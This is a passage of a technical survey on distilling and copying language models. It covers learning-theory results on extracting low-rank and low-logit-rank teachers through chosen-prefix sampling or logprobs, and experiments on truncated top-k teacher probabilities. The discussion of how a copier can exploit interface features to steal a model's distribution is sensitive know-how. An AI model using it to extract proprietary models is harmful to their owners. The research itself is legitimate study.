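A student can also solve this problem without choosing prefixes if the interface returns logprobs for the text the teacher writes. A last bit with probability 0.75 is the true parity, and one with probability 0.25 is the opposite of the true parity. Each text therefore gives an exact linear equation in 100 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination finds the subset from 110 texts with a probability above 99.9%.

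Other teachers are practical to learn only if the learner chooses the prefix. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules, and finally accepts or rejects the string. Consider a teacher that writes a random string followed by the automaton's verdict. The verdict always has probability 1, so logprobs on the teacher's own output add no useful information to the text. A learner who chooses the prefix can get the verdict on any string. As Kakade and colleagues point out, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 gives such learners a strong computational advantage over those who receive random examples.

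### Learning a low-rank teacher from its continuations

Kakade and colleagues wanted one method for a much wider family of teachers, starting with hidden Markov models, which move at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emit a token at each step. They define an exact conditional probability oracle, which amounts to evaluator access, and a conditional sampling oracle, which is chosen-prefix sampling. Later work calls chosen-prefix sampling the conditional query model.

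Their results cover any distribution of low rank. The rank is defined using a table for each position in the text, with a column for every possible prefix up to that position and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of the continuation given the prefix. The distribution has rank at most S if every table has some S columns whose weighted sums give all the others. The parity teacher has rank 2 because the probabilities of its continuations depend only on whether the secret bits so far contain an even or an odd number of ones. Each table therefore has at most two distinct columns, although the total number of columns is exponential. A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S.

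Kakade and colleagues can efficiently learn every low-rank distribution over a two-token vocabulary from exact probabilities and ordinary samples. To learn from conditional samples, they need an extra condition called high fidelity, which is unrelated to the fidelity of a copy. Roughly, it requires the differences between columns to be large enough to estimate from samples. The parity teacher meets this condition, but some hidden Markov models miss it by an exponential margin, and the paper leaves those cases open.

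Liu and Moitra (2024) removed the condition in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*. They assume that the teacher's distribution has rank at most S, that every text has exactly T tokens, and that the learner can sample continuations of any prefix. With probability at least 1 − η, their algorithm produces a copy within η of the teacher in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. For a copy within 0.05 of the teacher, the probability that a sampled text has any given property differs by at most five percentage points between the two models. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, T, 1/η and the vocabulary size O.

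The algorithm first turns samples into scores. It estimates the next-token distribution at each prefix it needs from repeated draws, and multiplies these estimates to score whole strings. It records each estimate and reuses it whenever the prefix comes up again, which keeps all the scores consistent with a single distribution close to the teacher's. It also raises very small estimates to a minimum value, which hardly changes the total variation distance. If every next-token estimate is within ε/T of the truth, the distribution over whole texts is within ε.

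The exact-probability algorithm of Kakade and colleagues wouldn't work on these scores, because the recorded distribution is only close to a low-rank one. Liu and Moitra instead sample a manageable number of prefixes and continuations, compute that part of the table, and select from it at most S representative prefixes of each length. Weighted sums of the representatives' columns, with weights of limited size, approximate the column of almost any prefix the teacher would write.

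To generate text, the copy keeps a set of weights on the representative prefixes. At each step it mixes their next-token distributions with those weights, samples a token, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then expresses the result in terms of representative prefixes one token longer. Each conversion adds a little error, and a natural way of keeping the weights small can double the existing error every time, which would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 tokens. Liu and Moitra instead choose the new weights by minimising a KL divergence. If the true distribution is itself a permitted mixture, moving to the nearest permitted mixture in this sense can't increase the KL divergence from the true distribution to the copy, so the errors add up instead of multiplying.

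So chosen-prefix sampling is enough to copy any low-rank teacher efficiently, even if the interface returns no logprobs. But modern language models aren't low-rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that if one samples prefixes from such a model, the continuations likely after one prefix are practically impossible after the others. The columns for different prefixes barely overlap, so none is a weighted sum of the rest, and the rank keeps growing as one adds prefixes.

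### Low rank in the logits

Golowich, Liu and Shetty build a different table, with a row for every prefix and a column for every pair of a following stretch of text and a candidate next token. Each entry is the token's logprob after the prefix and the following stretch, minus the average logprob over the vocabulary at that point. A model has logit rank d if every such table has rank at most d. All later logits are then linear functions of d numbers computed from the prefix. Even models of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity, so plain samples are not enough to learn this class either.

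When the following stretch is empty, low rank follows from the usual architecture, because the final layer computes all the logits as a linear function of one hidden vector. For longer stretches, low rank is an empirical claim. Golowich and colleagues cite earlier work from 2025 that found approximately low logit rank in a wide range of modern models. That work also showed that one can generate a model's reply to a prompt by querying the model only on unrelated prompts.

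Their own test used OLMo2-1b, an open model. They sampled 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations, each of 1 to 20 tokens, and measured how well tables of rank 5 to 500 could approximate the table of logits. The average error was about the same for tables with half or a quarter as many entries, which suggests it would also be similar for the full table, which is too large to compute. The error fell as a power of the rank, with an exponent of about −0.1, so a hundredfold increase in rank reduces the error by a factor of only about 1.6.

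The learning algorithm uses a logit oracle, which gives full vectors at any prefix. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. For each position in the text, keep a list of test continuations, starting with one.
2. Sample many prefixes from the teacher and query the logits along the test continuations. Select representative prefixes whose rows reproduce almost all the others as weighted sums, with no weight larger than 2 in size.
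3. Sample fresh texts. At each position, solve a linear program for weights that fit the test continuations, covering all positions up to that one together. Solving for them jointly stops the weights from growing exponentially along the text.
4. Check whether these weights also predict the teacher's logits on continuations outside the list. If a prediction is too far off, add that continuation to the list and return to step 2.
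5. Once every check passes, stop. To write text, solve the linear program again for each token and apply the softmax.

The loop must end because each failed check reveals a direction that the earlier test continuations missed. In a d-dimensional space, this can happen only about d times per position, up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee again assumes texts of a fixed length T. Let V be the vocabulary size and ε₀ the average error of the best rank-d approximation to the teacher's logits. The average runs over spliced texts, in which the start of one text by the teacher leads into a later part of another, with a random token at the join and a random token to be scored. The approximation must also have factors of bounded size, but the bound enters only through its logarithm. If the learner has exact logits, the copy is then, with high probability, within total variation distance ε of the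 teacher, for any ε that satisfies

ε ≥ (T³¹ · d^9.5 · V⁴ · ε₀)^(1/9)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Logits with errors no larger than ε₀ would also do. The number of queries is about T¹³ · d⁴ · V / ε⁴. (The theorem as printed has V⁴ here, but its proof uses V.)

Splicing matters because the approximation may be poor on text the teacher would almost never write. The algorithm queries only these spliced texts, so it is enough to assume that the approximation is good on average over them. Liu and Moitra's algorithm can query some strings exponentially more often than the teacher would write them, so a good average does not guarantee a good approximation on those strings.

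Golowich and colleagues describe their result as the first complete learning guarantee for a model that plausibly captures modern language models. Real models do seem to have the kind of structure the theorem describes, but the theorem requires far more of it than anyone has measured so far. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if ε₀ is below d^−9.5, even ignoring T and V. Between rank 5 and rank 500, the error would have to fall by a factor of 10¹⁹, but in OLMo2-1b it fell by a factor of about 1.6. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d.

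Its other evidence is a demonstration in which a simplified version of the algorithm, run on the small story-writing model TinyStories-8M, produced a copy of rank 4,000. The copy wrote recognisable children's stories, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". Readable output shows that the method can run, but it is weak evidence of how closely the copy matches the original.

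### Why rare tokens need scores

Samples were enough for Liu and Moitra because combining probabilities with weights of limited size keeps small probabilities small. If a token is very rare after every representative prefix, it is also rare after any prefix whose probabilities are a combination of theirs. Combining logits doesn't guarantee this.

A model with a vocabulary of two tokens might have logits of (40, 0) after prefix A and (40, 20) after prefix B. The second token then has a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after A and 2 × 10⁻⁹ after B, so a million draws after each prefix would almost certainly contain only the first token. After a third prefix, the second token would have a probability of 27% if the logits were one-fortieth of those after A, and 38% if they were one-fortieth of those after B. No realistic amount of sampling at A and B could detect the difference between their logits,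 but the same difference, scaled down, changes the probability after the third prefix by eleven percentage points.

Golowich and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes to estimate logits by resampling. If every centred logit lies between −λ and λ, each token has a probability of at least e^(−2λ)/V. Estimating all the logits at one prefix to within an error of a then takes on the order of e^(2λ) · V / a² samples, times a logarithmic factor. With λ = 10, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a = 0.1, e^(2λ) · V / a² is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

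Raising the temperature reduces the number of draws needed. At a temperature of 10, the same logits lie between −1 and 1. The estimates must be ten times as precise to offset the scaling, but the count still drops to about 7 × 10⁹ draws. That is still far too many to be practical, but it is more than 600,000 times smaller, so an interface that allows high temperatures reveals much more about rare tokens than one that doesn't. As of December 2025, Golowich and colleagues listed as an open problem whether conditional samples alone suffice to learn models of low logit rank without an exponential number of draws. A positive answer, if it extended to exponentially small errors, would also settle what appears to be an open question about learning certain Boolean functions from queries.

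A copier who loses logprobs but can still choose prefixes can estimate the probabilities of common tokens by sampling, but this takes more queries, like the 74 draws that replaced each probability query in the parity example. The copier effectively can't estimate the probabilities of rare tokens. Whether that matters depends on what the copy is for. Leaving out a token of probability 10⁻⁹ changes the total variation distance at that prefix by 10⁻⁹, which no reader of the copy's output would notice, but it makes the forward KL infinite. It can also spoil a method that, like the one above, reconstructs one prefix's logits from another's.

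Losing the choice of prefix can do more harm, as the automaton shows. Extra samples don't make up for it, with or without logprobs, because the teacher may never write the informative prefixes. So it matters whether a commercial product lets the caller write the opening of the reply, and not all of them do.

### The distance from theorem to training run

The copies in these theorems are algorithms that store representative prefixes and solve an optimisation problem to generate each token, not neural networks. None of the proofs implies that a student trained by gradient descent would succeed with the same queries. In the parity example, Gaussian elimination recovers the subset from 110 texts with logprobs, but gradient descent works by small improvements, and a partly right subset predicts no better than a wrong one.

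The query counts in these results also can't be used to plan the copying of a real model. For texts of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula of Golowich and colleagues gives 10⁴³ queries before constants and logarithmic factors. Liu and Moitra don't state their exponents in the main theorem. A polynomial bound does show that the number of queries doesn't grow exponentially, and a careful analysis of the same algorithm might lower the number a great deal.

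If noisy parity is as hard to learn as is generally believed, some teachers are hard to copy from text alone, but this doesn't show that ordinary language models are among them. Kim and Rush's translation students improved by training on nothing but their teacher's output. Natural language is also easier to learn in steps than parity, because a student that has learned half of a language's grammar already predicts the next word better than one that has learned none, and later updates can build on that progress.

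## Experiments on truncated probability vectors

Developers who compute a teacher's probabilities in advance rarely store complete vectors. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, estimate that storing them for a trillion tokens of training text would take 128 petabytes with the Llama 3 vocabulary. Most developers store top-k lists instead, and a customer whose interface returns only a few top logprobs has to work with a similar list. Although these lists usually hold most of the probability, truncation made a student worse than one trained with no teacher in some experiments, while in others 15 tokens worked as well as 150,000.

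### What truncation leaves out of the loss

Call the k retained tokens the head and all the others the tail. Let M be the total probability that the teacher gives to the head, so the tail mass is 1 − M, and let S be the student's total for the same tokens. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, split the forward KL exactly into parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = M · KL(within head) + (1 − M) · KL(within tail) + [ M log(M/S) + (1 − M) log((1 − M)/(1 − S)) ]

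The two "within" terms compare teacher and student after rescaling each model's probabilities within the head or tail to sum to one. The bracket compares how the two models divide their probability between head and tail. In the running example with k = 2, the head is "cat" and "fox", M is 0.92 and S is 0.75. The forward KL of 0.13 consists of 0.030 from within the head, 0.004 from within the tail and 0.097 from the bracket. In this case, the total probability the teacher gives the rare words matters much more than how it divides that total among them.

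A trainer who has stored only the head can't compute the within-tail term. Computing the bracket requires only M, the sum of the stored probabilities, but the two usual ways of truncating the loss both get the bracket wrong.

In teacher-only truncation, the trainer drops the tail tokens from the teacher's vector and leaves the student's vector whole. Anshumann and colleagues prove that the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token v is then M · p(v) − q(v) in the head and M · p(v) in the tail. With the teacher's full vector, it would be p(v) − q(v) for every token. If the student matches the teacher exactly, the full gradient is zero, but the truncated gradient is −0.058 for "cat", −0.016 for "fox", 0.055 for "dog" and 0.018 for "rabbit", so the next update moves probability from the tail to the head. The truncated gradient reaches zero only when the student gives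 0.78 to "cat", 0.22 to "fox" and nothing to the other two. The student is then overconfident, because every probability in the head is too large by a factor of 1/M. Some papers, including *Let the Data Decide*, first rescale the teacher's head to sum to one. This multiplies the gradient by 1/M and leads to the same overconfident student.

In two-sided truncation, the trainer rescales both models' heads to sum to one and compares only those. The loss is then just the within-head term. Tail tokens receive no gradient, so the loss neither drives their probability to zero nor keeps the student's tail mass near the teacher's.

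### Pre-training with a truncated teacher

Anshumann and colleagues measured how much teacher-only truncation harms distillation. They trained 300-million-parameter students from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. For comparison, they trained one student without a teacher and one on the teacher's full probability vectors. The loss in the table is the average negative logprob of the actual next token. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

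| Training target | Distinct tokens stored per position | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus token only, no teacher | – | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top-k | 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top-k | 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top-k | 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Top-k, missing mass spread evenly | 50 | 2.85 | 0.4% |
| Top-k with ghost token | 50 | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| Top-k, missing mass on corpus token | 50 | 2.76 | 1.3% |
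| Random draws from the teacher | 12 | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full vector | all | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Distilling from full probability vectors lowers the student's loss by 0.06, while distilling from only the 12 most likely tokens raises it by the same amount. By the paper's unrounded figures, a student trained on the k most likely tokens keeps 5% of the benefit of distillation at k = 50, 55% at k = 100 and 77% at k = 300. Varying k keeps more of the benefit at the same average length. Lists that stopped once they held 98% of the probability or reached 100 tokens averaged 50 tokens and kept 47% of the benefit.

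Calibration error grows as k shrinks, reaching 10.6% at k = 3, as the factor 1/M predicts. The teacher was almost perfectly calibrated, so the overconfidence comes from truncation. Differences of less than a percentage point probably mean little, since the paper lists both 1.2% and 0.4% as the calibration error of the student trained without a teacher.

Truncation also harms the student whenever the next token in the text is outside the head. The target for that token is zero, so the update makes it less likely even though it occurs in the text. *Let the Data Decide* reports how often this happens with DeepSeek V3.1 as the teacher on a corpus of general text, mathematics and code. The actual next token was outside the head at 28% of positions with k = 1, 6.5% with k = 16 and 1.2% with k = 256.

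Anshumann and colleagues tried several ways to reassign the missing probability. Spreading it evenly over the vocabulary fixes the calibration but makes the loss worse, because real tail probabilities are far from even. A better repair adds a "ghost token" to both distributions to hold each one's total tail mass. This restores the bracket in the three-part sum and leaves out only the within-tail term. Head tokens then get exactly the gradient they would get from the full vector. Tail tokens rise or fall together, in proportion to the student's probabilities, because the teacher's split between them is still missing. With 50 tokens, the ghost token raises the share of the benefit from 5% to 59%. A copier can use it with any interface that returns true logprobs, since subtracting the listed probabilities from one gives the tail mass.

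Giving the missing probability to the token that comes next in the corpus works better still, keeping 83% of the benefit with 50 tokens and 97% with 100. The target is still biased because the corpus token is usually in the head already. If the corpus followed the teacher's distribution in the running example, the average target for "cat" would be 0.72 + 0.08 × 0.72 ≈ 0.78, as overconfident as before, and the average target for "dog" would be 0.005 instead of 0.06. The correction is larger when the head holds less probability. With M = 0.5, head probabilities are 1.5 times too large on average instead of twice too large. The method also gives a rare token a positive target when that token occurs, which probably explains much of the gain.

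Truncated lists still gave a higher loss than full vectors did in larger runs, which distilled Llama-3-8B into 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens. The loss was 2.37 without a teacher, 2.50 with top-12 lists, 2.40 with top-50 lists and 2.34 with full vectors. The average zero-shot benchmark score was 55.6 without a teacher, 56.6 with top-12, 57.1 with top-50 and 57.5 with full vectors. The top-12 student predicted text worse than the student with no teacher but scored higher on the benchmarks.

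In their 2025 study, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues also found that truncation raised validation loss substantially. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, call this the most controlled measurement they know of. Loss was 0.11 nats higher at k = 128 than at k = 32,768 (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural, as they are throughout here). Keeping only the tokens that made up 90% of the probability raised loss by 0.13 nats. For Anshumann and colleagues' small students, loss rose by only about 0.02 nats at k = 100, so an increase measured with one teacher and corpus doesn't carry over to another.

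### Random draws instead of the top k

Anshumann and colleagues also propose a target that is as compact as a short list but unbiased. At each position, they draw 50 tokens from the teacher's distribution and use the observed frequencies as the target. Common tokens recur, so 50 draws contain about 12 distinct tokens on average. Each distinct token takes three bytes to store, with 17 bits for its identity and 7 for its count, so a trillion positions would take about 36 terabytes.

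A student trained on these frequencies reached a loss of 2.75, the same as one trained on full vectors. A student trained with an average of five distinct tokens per position also reached 2.75. With an average of 2.4 distinct tokens, the loss was 2.77, and plain top-k needed 100 tokens to reach that loss.

At any single position, top-k is the closer approximation. Of all ways to keep k tokens and rescale them, keeping the most probable ones gives the smallest total absolute error, 2(1 − M). But this error always favours the most probable tokens, so it builds up over a batch, while sampling errors vary in direction between positions and largely cancel. To measure the effect, Anshumann and colleagues computed the gradient of a 300-million-parameter model over one large batch with each kind of target. The top-12 gradient pointed 58° away from the full-vector gradient and was 2.4 times as long.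 With top-300 lists, the angle was still 30°. With random draws that averaged 12 distinct tokens, the angle was 4° and the length was correct.

The sampled tokens have to come from a distribution close to the teacher's own. Temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2 worked about equally well, provided the trainers reweighted the tokens to correct for the temperature. Drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and reweighting them gave a target that was correct on average but so noisy that training diverged.

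A copier who never sees a logprob can also build this target, by sampling the next token 50 times from each prefix. Chosen-prefix sampling can therefore, in principle, train a student about as well as full vectors can, and better than an unrepaired top-50 list. But it requires many samples. The small experiment above would need 500 billion for its 10 billion training tokens, and a fine-tuning corpus of 10 million tokens would need 500 million.

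The differences in loss disappeared with longer training. After 100 billion tokens, 300-million-parameter students had a loss of 2.48 whether they trained on full vectors, random draws or the corpus alone. Both distilled students still averaged 46.2 on benchmarks, against 45.0 for the student trained on the corpus alone.

One can also keep the head exactly and sample only the tail. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* for lenses, which are small trained decoders that turn a model's internal activations into next-token distributions. With two-sided truncation at k = 256, the forward KL of a final-layer lens for GPT-2 was 0.054, compared with 0.043 when they trained on the full vocabulary. That increase isn't much larger than chance variation, since a full-vocabulary baseline ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 over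 three random seeds. Truncation did worse on early layers, so they added weighted samples from the tail, which make the average gradient equal to the full-vocabulary gradient again.

### A loss that ignores tail mass

With two-sided truncation, the loss depends only on the ratios between retained probabilities. Lowering every retained logit by the same amount therefore moves probability from the head to the tail without changing the loss.

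Khanbayov and Kurban illustrate this with a vocabulary of twelve tokens and k = 4. The teacher's four retained probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 after rescaling, and its tail mass is 0.20. One student matches the teacher exactly. The other has the same logits except that the four retained ones are lower by log 6. Before normalisation, this divides the total weight of the retained tokens by six, from 0.80 to 0.133, and leaves the tail's weight at 0.20, so the student's tail mass is 0.20/0.333 = 0.60. The truncated loss is zero for both students, although the second has a forward KL of 0.335 nats from the teacher.

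Their theorem extends the example to real networks, which compute all their logits from one hidden vector. The truncated loss at a position constrains this vector in at most k − 1 directions. With k = 64 and a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, the vector can move in at least 1,985 directions without changing the loss, and such moves generally change the tail mass. Khanbayov and Kurban checked this on Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The gradient of the loss in these directions was zero up to rounding error, but the part of the tail mass's gradient in the same directions had 32% of the full gradient's length at k = 64, 17% at k = 256 and 0.3% at k = 1,024.

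With a zero gradient, the loss never corrects tail mass after something else has moved it, though the zero gradient doesn't move it by itself. Because all positions share the same parameters, an update that helps at one position can easily move the tail mass at another. The free directions also differ between positions, and for k = 64 no free direction is common to all positions once there are more than about 33, so the theorem doesn't imply that a whole network can drift without affecting the loss. Khanbayov and Kurban rely instead on an identity that holds for any number of positions together: the full-vocabulary gradient equals the truncated gradient plus a term that depends on the two models' tails. Training on the truncated loss never computes that term.

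To see whether tail mass drifts in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps with Llama-3.1-8B as its teacher and k = 256, repeating each run with six random seeds. At the start, the student placed an average of 0.050 of its probability outside the teacher's top 256 tokens, compared with 0.022 for the teacher. With full vectors, the student's figure fell slightly, to 0.047. With two-sided truncation, it rose to 0.078 and was still rising at the end. This drift is the opposite of the overconfidence that teacher-only truncation produces. Much of the extra probability went to common word fragments such as "re", "pre" and "un", which are plausible at many positions but rarely the most likely choice.

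When Khanbayov and Kurban added ordinary next-token training on the corpus, the truncated student ended at 0.054 instead of 0.078. This cut its gap to the full-vector student by about three quarters, but it still finished further from the teacher than it had started. A larger k also helped. Without the corpus loss, the average difference between the student's and the teacher's tail mass was 0.279 at k = 16, 0.057 at k = 256 and 0.005 at k = 4,096, partly because a longer list leaves less probability in the tail.

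One of their predictions failed. They expected the truncated gradient to shrink to zero during long training while the full-vocabulary gradient levelled off. Over 5,000 steps, the truncated gradient's size fell from 0.162 to about 0.134 and stayed there, while the full-vocabulary gradient's kept growing, from 0.152 to 0.173. The student never reached the optimum described in the theory, but the growing full-vocabulary gradient shows that the truncated loss left a widening error uncorrected.

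### When the head determines the tail

Anyone who knows the teacher's output matrix can calculate the tail from a sufficiently long head. The matrix converts the final hidden vector, which has d unknown entries, into logits, so each logit is a known linear function of those entries. Subtracting one retained logprob from another cancels the normalising constant and gives one linear equation in the d unknowns. A list of k tokens gives k − 1 equations, and solving for the hidden vector takes d independent ones, so k must be at least d + 1. Multiplying the hidden vector by the matrix then gives the logit of every token in the vocabulary.

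Khanbayov and Kurban take this threshold from earlier work on extracting models' output layers and test it on seven open models with d between 2,048 and 8,192. At k = d + 1, the reconstructed distribution matched the teacher's almost perfectly for all seven. Far below the threshold, it could be badly wrong. With k = 256, the best guess for Qwen3-1.7B had a forward KL of 0.485 from the teacher's distribution. The distillation studies they survey used lists roughly 14 to 500 times too short to determine the teacher's vector.

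A developer who has the teacher's weights can save space by storing the hidden vector instead of d + 1 logprobs, since both contain the same information. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden vector takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for the full vector of logits and 1,536 for a top-256 list. Khanbayov and Kurban report that DeepSeek already stores hidden vectors.

A copier who doesn't know the output matrix can't solve the equations, however long the list is. The threshold also applies to one position at a time, whereas a student learns from millions of positions whose lists contain different tokens. When k is far below d + 1, the trainer can't reconstruct the teacher's tail at a given position, but the student may still learn something about the tail from other positions.

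### Studies in which a small k does no harm

Ghita and Desai distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B on 536,258 chat examples with written-out reasoning. On this text, the teacher's 15 most probable tokens hold at least 99% of its probability at 93.4% of positions, and at least 90% at 99.0% of positions. They trained students using two-sided truncation, with values of k from 15 to 75,968 and without a loss on the corpus tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions that test knowledge and reasoning, students trained with k = 15 averaged 47.7% over three seeds, compared with 47.4% for students trained on the full vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The average for every other k was within about a third of a point of the full-vocabulary score.

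This test may not be very sensitive to harm from truncation. The student was already a finished model, and its MMLU-Pro score fell after distillation at every value of k. Ghita and Desai also found that the full-vocabulary forward KL from the teacher rose at the smallest values of k, even as the truncated training loss fell from 0.424 to 0.375. The truncated loss fell because it omitted more of the vocabulary, so it can't be used to judge which student is closer to the teacher.

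Ghita and Desai repeated the result at k = 15 and k = 152 with a larger pair, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, but short lists sometimes kept students from closing their reasoning. Qwen3 models open and close their reasoning with tags. In preliminary runs, students often failed to write the closing tag, so Ghita and Desai added both tags to every list. With two Nemotron Nano models as teacher and student, k = 131 worked about as well as the full vocabulary. At k = 13 and k = 26, the students failed to close their reasoning, so Ghita and Desai couldn't score them. Two-sided truncation gives no gradient to a token outside the list, which would explain how a student can fail to write one important token while still choosing other tokens well.

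*Let the Data Decide* also reports that most benchmark scores barely depend on k. The student had 24 billion parameters, 4.5 billion of them active for each token, and trained on 100 billion tokens with teacher-only truncation. On MMLU, an older knowledge benchmark, it scored between 67.9% and 69.2% for k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, with no steady trend. Math scores varied much more with k. With 16 attempts per problem, the student solved 35% of a set of 500 problems at k = 1, 55% at k = 4, 56% at k = 16, and 31% at both k = 64 and k = 256.

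The paper explains the peak as a trade-off. A very short list often excludes the actual next token, while a long list spreads the target thinly over many alternatives. Sharpening the k = 256 lists with a temperature of 0.5 raised the score only to 38%, so a sharper target can't be the whole explanation. The student trained on the corpus tokens alone scored 61%, higher than any student trained on the lists. The sweep stops at k = 256, so it can't show how much any of the lists lost compared with full vectors.

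### Which explanations fit the results

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Teacher-only truncation inflates the head's probabilities by a common factor, and two-sided truncation compares their ratios, so neither trains the student to change the order of its top choices. Ghita and Desai generated answers by greedy decoding, which uses only the top choice, whereas a loss or a KL divergence also depends on the sizes of the probabilities. The two kinds of measure gave different results within a single experiment by Anshumann and colleagues, in which the top-12 student had the worst loss of the 3-billion-parameter students but still beat the undistilled one on zero-shot tests.

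Random sampling should reveal more of the damage from truncation than greedy decoding does, and some evidence supports this. Anshumann and colleagues sampled answers from their students at temperature 1 and had a larger model grade them. The top-12 student averaged 58.0, below both the undistilled student (60.2) and the full-vector student (62.2). The grades look noisy, though, because the student trained on random draws scored 65.6, well above the full-vector student, even though its targets only approximated the full vectors.

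Khanbayov and Kurban tested how the list length k affects fidelity alone, measured by forward KL on held-out text. They imitated three settings from the literature (task fine-tuning, pre-training and tool use). In all three, the KL fell with every increase in k up to 4,096, the largest value they tried, although the gain beyond k = 1,024 was at most 0.85%. They had predicted that the best k would be smaller where the teacher ranked its tail tokens less consistently, but the results contradicted this.

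Results on predicting held-out text are less consistent. Khanbayov and Kurban compared two-sided top-1,024 lists with exact full-vocabulary targets on five teacher–student pairs, using perplexity (the exponential of the average loss; lower is better). Full-vocabulary targets gave clearly lower perplexity with Gemma-3-4B as teacher (14.3 against 15.4) and slightly lower perplexity with a Llama and a SmolLM2 teacher. They gave higher perplexity with the two Qwen3 teachers (18.6 against 18.3 and 13.9 against 13.7).

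Khanbayov and Kurban do not explain the Qwen3 result. The Qwen3 teachers' tail probabilities may predict human text less well than the student's own. Training on full vectors would then pass the teacher's errors to the student, as in the earlier experiments with inaccurate teachers, while a truncated loss would leave the student's tail largely unchanged. Each run covered only about a million tokens, so much of the student's original tail could have remained.

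The effect of truncation also depends on how uncertain the teacher is about the next token. The typical tail mass beyond k = 1,024 was 1.2% for the Gemma teacher and only about 0.05% for the Qwen3 teachers, and ranking the five pairs by tail mass nearly reproduced their ranking by the advantage of full vectors. Khanbayov and Kurban found a larger effect when they trained Qwen3-0.6B on text it had written itself, with Qwen3-8B as teacher and k = 100. Truncation raised the forward KL from 0.42 to 0.45 where the teacher's entropy was below the median, and from 0.59 to 4.03 where it was above. This result comes from a single pair, trained without any loss on corpus tokens, but it suggests why short lists do well on step-by-step reasoning, where 15 tokens hold nearly all the probability.

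A truncated list can retain nearly all of the teacher's probability and still omit an important token. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a 2026 paper on tool use by Shen, Chen and Mao, *When Top-k Misses the Decision*, in which the teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability. The token that determined which action to take was among those 32 on only 0.4% of the prompts examined.

The drift experiment showed that mixing in ordinary training on the corpus reduces the harm, but this can't explain why Ghita and Desai found no harm on MMLU-Pro, because they didn't mix in any. The choice between teacher-only and two-sided truncation doesn't seem to explain it either, because in an earlier, smaller sweep they found that both kinds produced students that generated text about equally well.

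The student's starting point may matter more. Anshumann and colleagues trained their students from scratch, so those students had to learn the tail from the truncated target. Ghita and Desai's students had already learned a tail in pre-training and only needed to keep it. None of these studies varied only the starting point.

The choice of models can affect fidelity more than the choice of k. In one set of Khanbayov and Kurban's short runs with k = 64, held-out forward KL was 0.43 after distilling Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B and 0.83 after distilling it into Qwen3-0.6B. Raising k to 1,024 for the smaller student reduced its KL only to 0.73.

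## Experiments comparing word-level and sequence-level training

Even a truncated list of the teacher's next-token probabilities gives the student more than one token per position, whereas text gives it only one. Most published comparisons can't show how much this extra information helps, because they change the training text along with the teacher's signal. In the few that keep the text fixed, training on the teacher's probabilities usually helps, though it often improves the student's probabilities more than the quality of its best answer.

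### Translation students in 2016

Kim and Rush tested both methods on two language pairs. For English to German, they had 4 million sentence pairs, a teacher with 221 million parameters, and two students with 84 million and 49 million. For Thai to English, they had only 90,000 sentence pairs, a teacher with 47 million parameters, and a student with 8 million. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. In each cell of the table below, the first score is for greedy decoding and the second is for beam search with five candidates.

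| Training | English–German, 84M student | English–German, 49M student | Thai–English, 8M student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 14.7 / 17.6 | 14.1 / 16.9 | 10.6 / 12.7 |
| Word-level | 15.4 / 17.7 | 14.9 / 17.6 | 11.8 / 13.6 |
| Sequence-level | 18.9 / 19.0 | 18.1 / 18.1 | 12.8 / 13.4 |
| Both | 18.7 / 18.9 | 17.9 / 18.8 | 13.7 / 14.2 |
| The teacher itself | 17.7 / 19.5 | 17.7 / 19.5 | 14.3 / 15.7 |

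Sequence-level training did clearly better on English to German, and most of its advantage appeared under greedy decoding. Without beam search, the larger student lost 2.9 points if it had trained without a teacher, 2.3 after word-level training and only 0.1 after sequence-level training. The sequence-level student concentrated more of its probability on one translation. Its greedy output held 16.9% of its total probability on average, compared with 0.9% for the student without a teacher and 1.0% for the word-level student. When one translation is that much more probable than the others, choosing the most probable word at each step usually finds it. With greedy decoding, the sequence-level student translated about ten times as many words per second as the teacher did with beam search.

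Under greedy decoding, the sequence-level student even beat its teacher, by 18.9 to 17.7, because it trained on text from beam search, which finds better translations than the teacher produces greedily. This student learned from both the teacher and a search procedure, whereas the word-level student learned from the teacher's probabilities on human translations. A student trained on plain samples gets no such help from search, so these results are little evidence of how useful sampled text is for distillation.

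The sequence-level student was also a much worse model of human translations. Its perplexity on them was 22.7, compared with 8.2 without a teacher and 8.0 after word-level training. This is expected, since it was trained on beam-search output.

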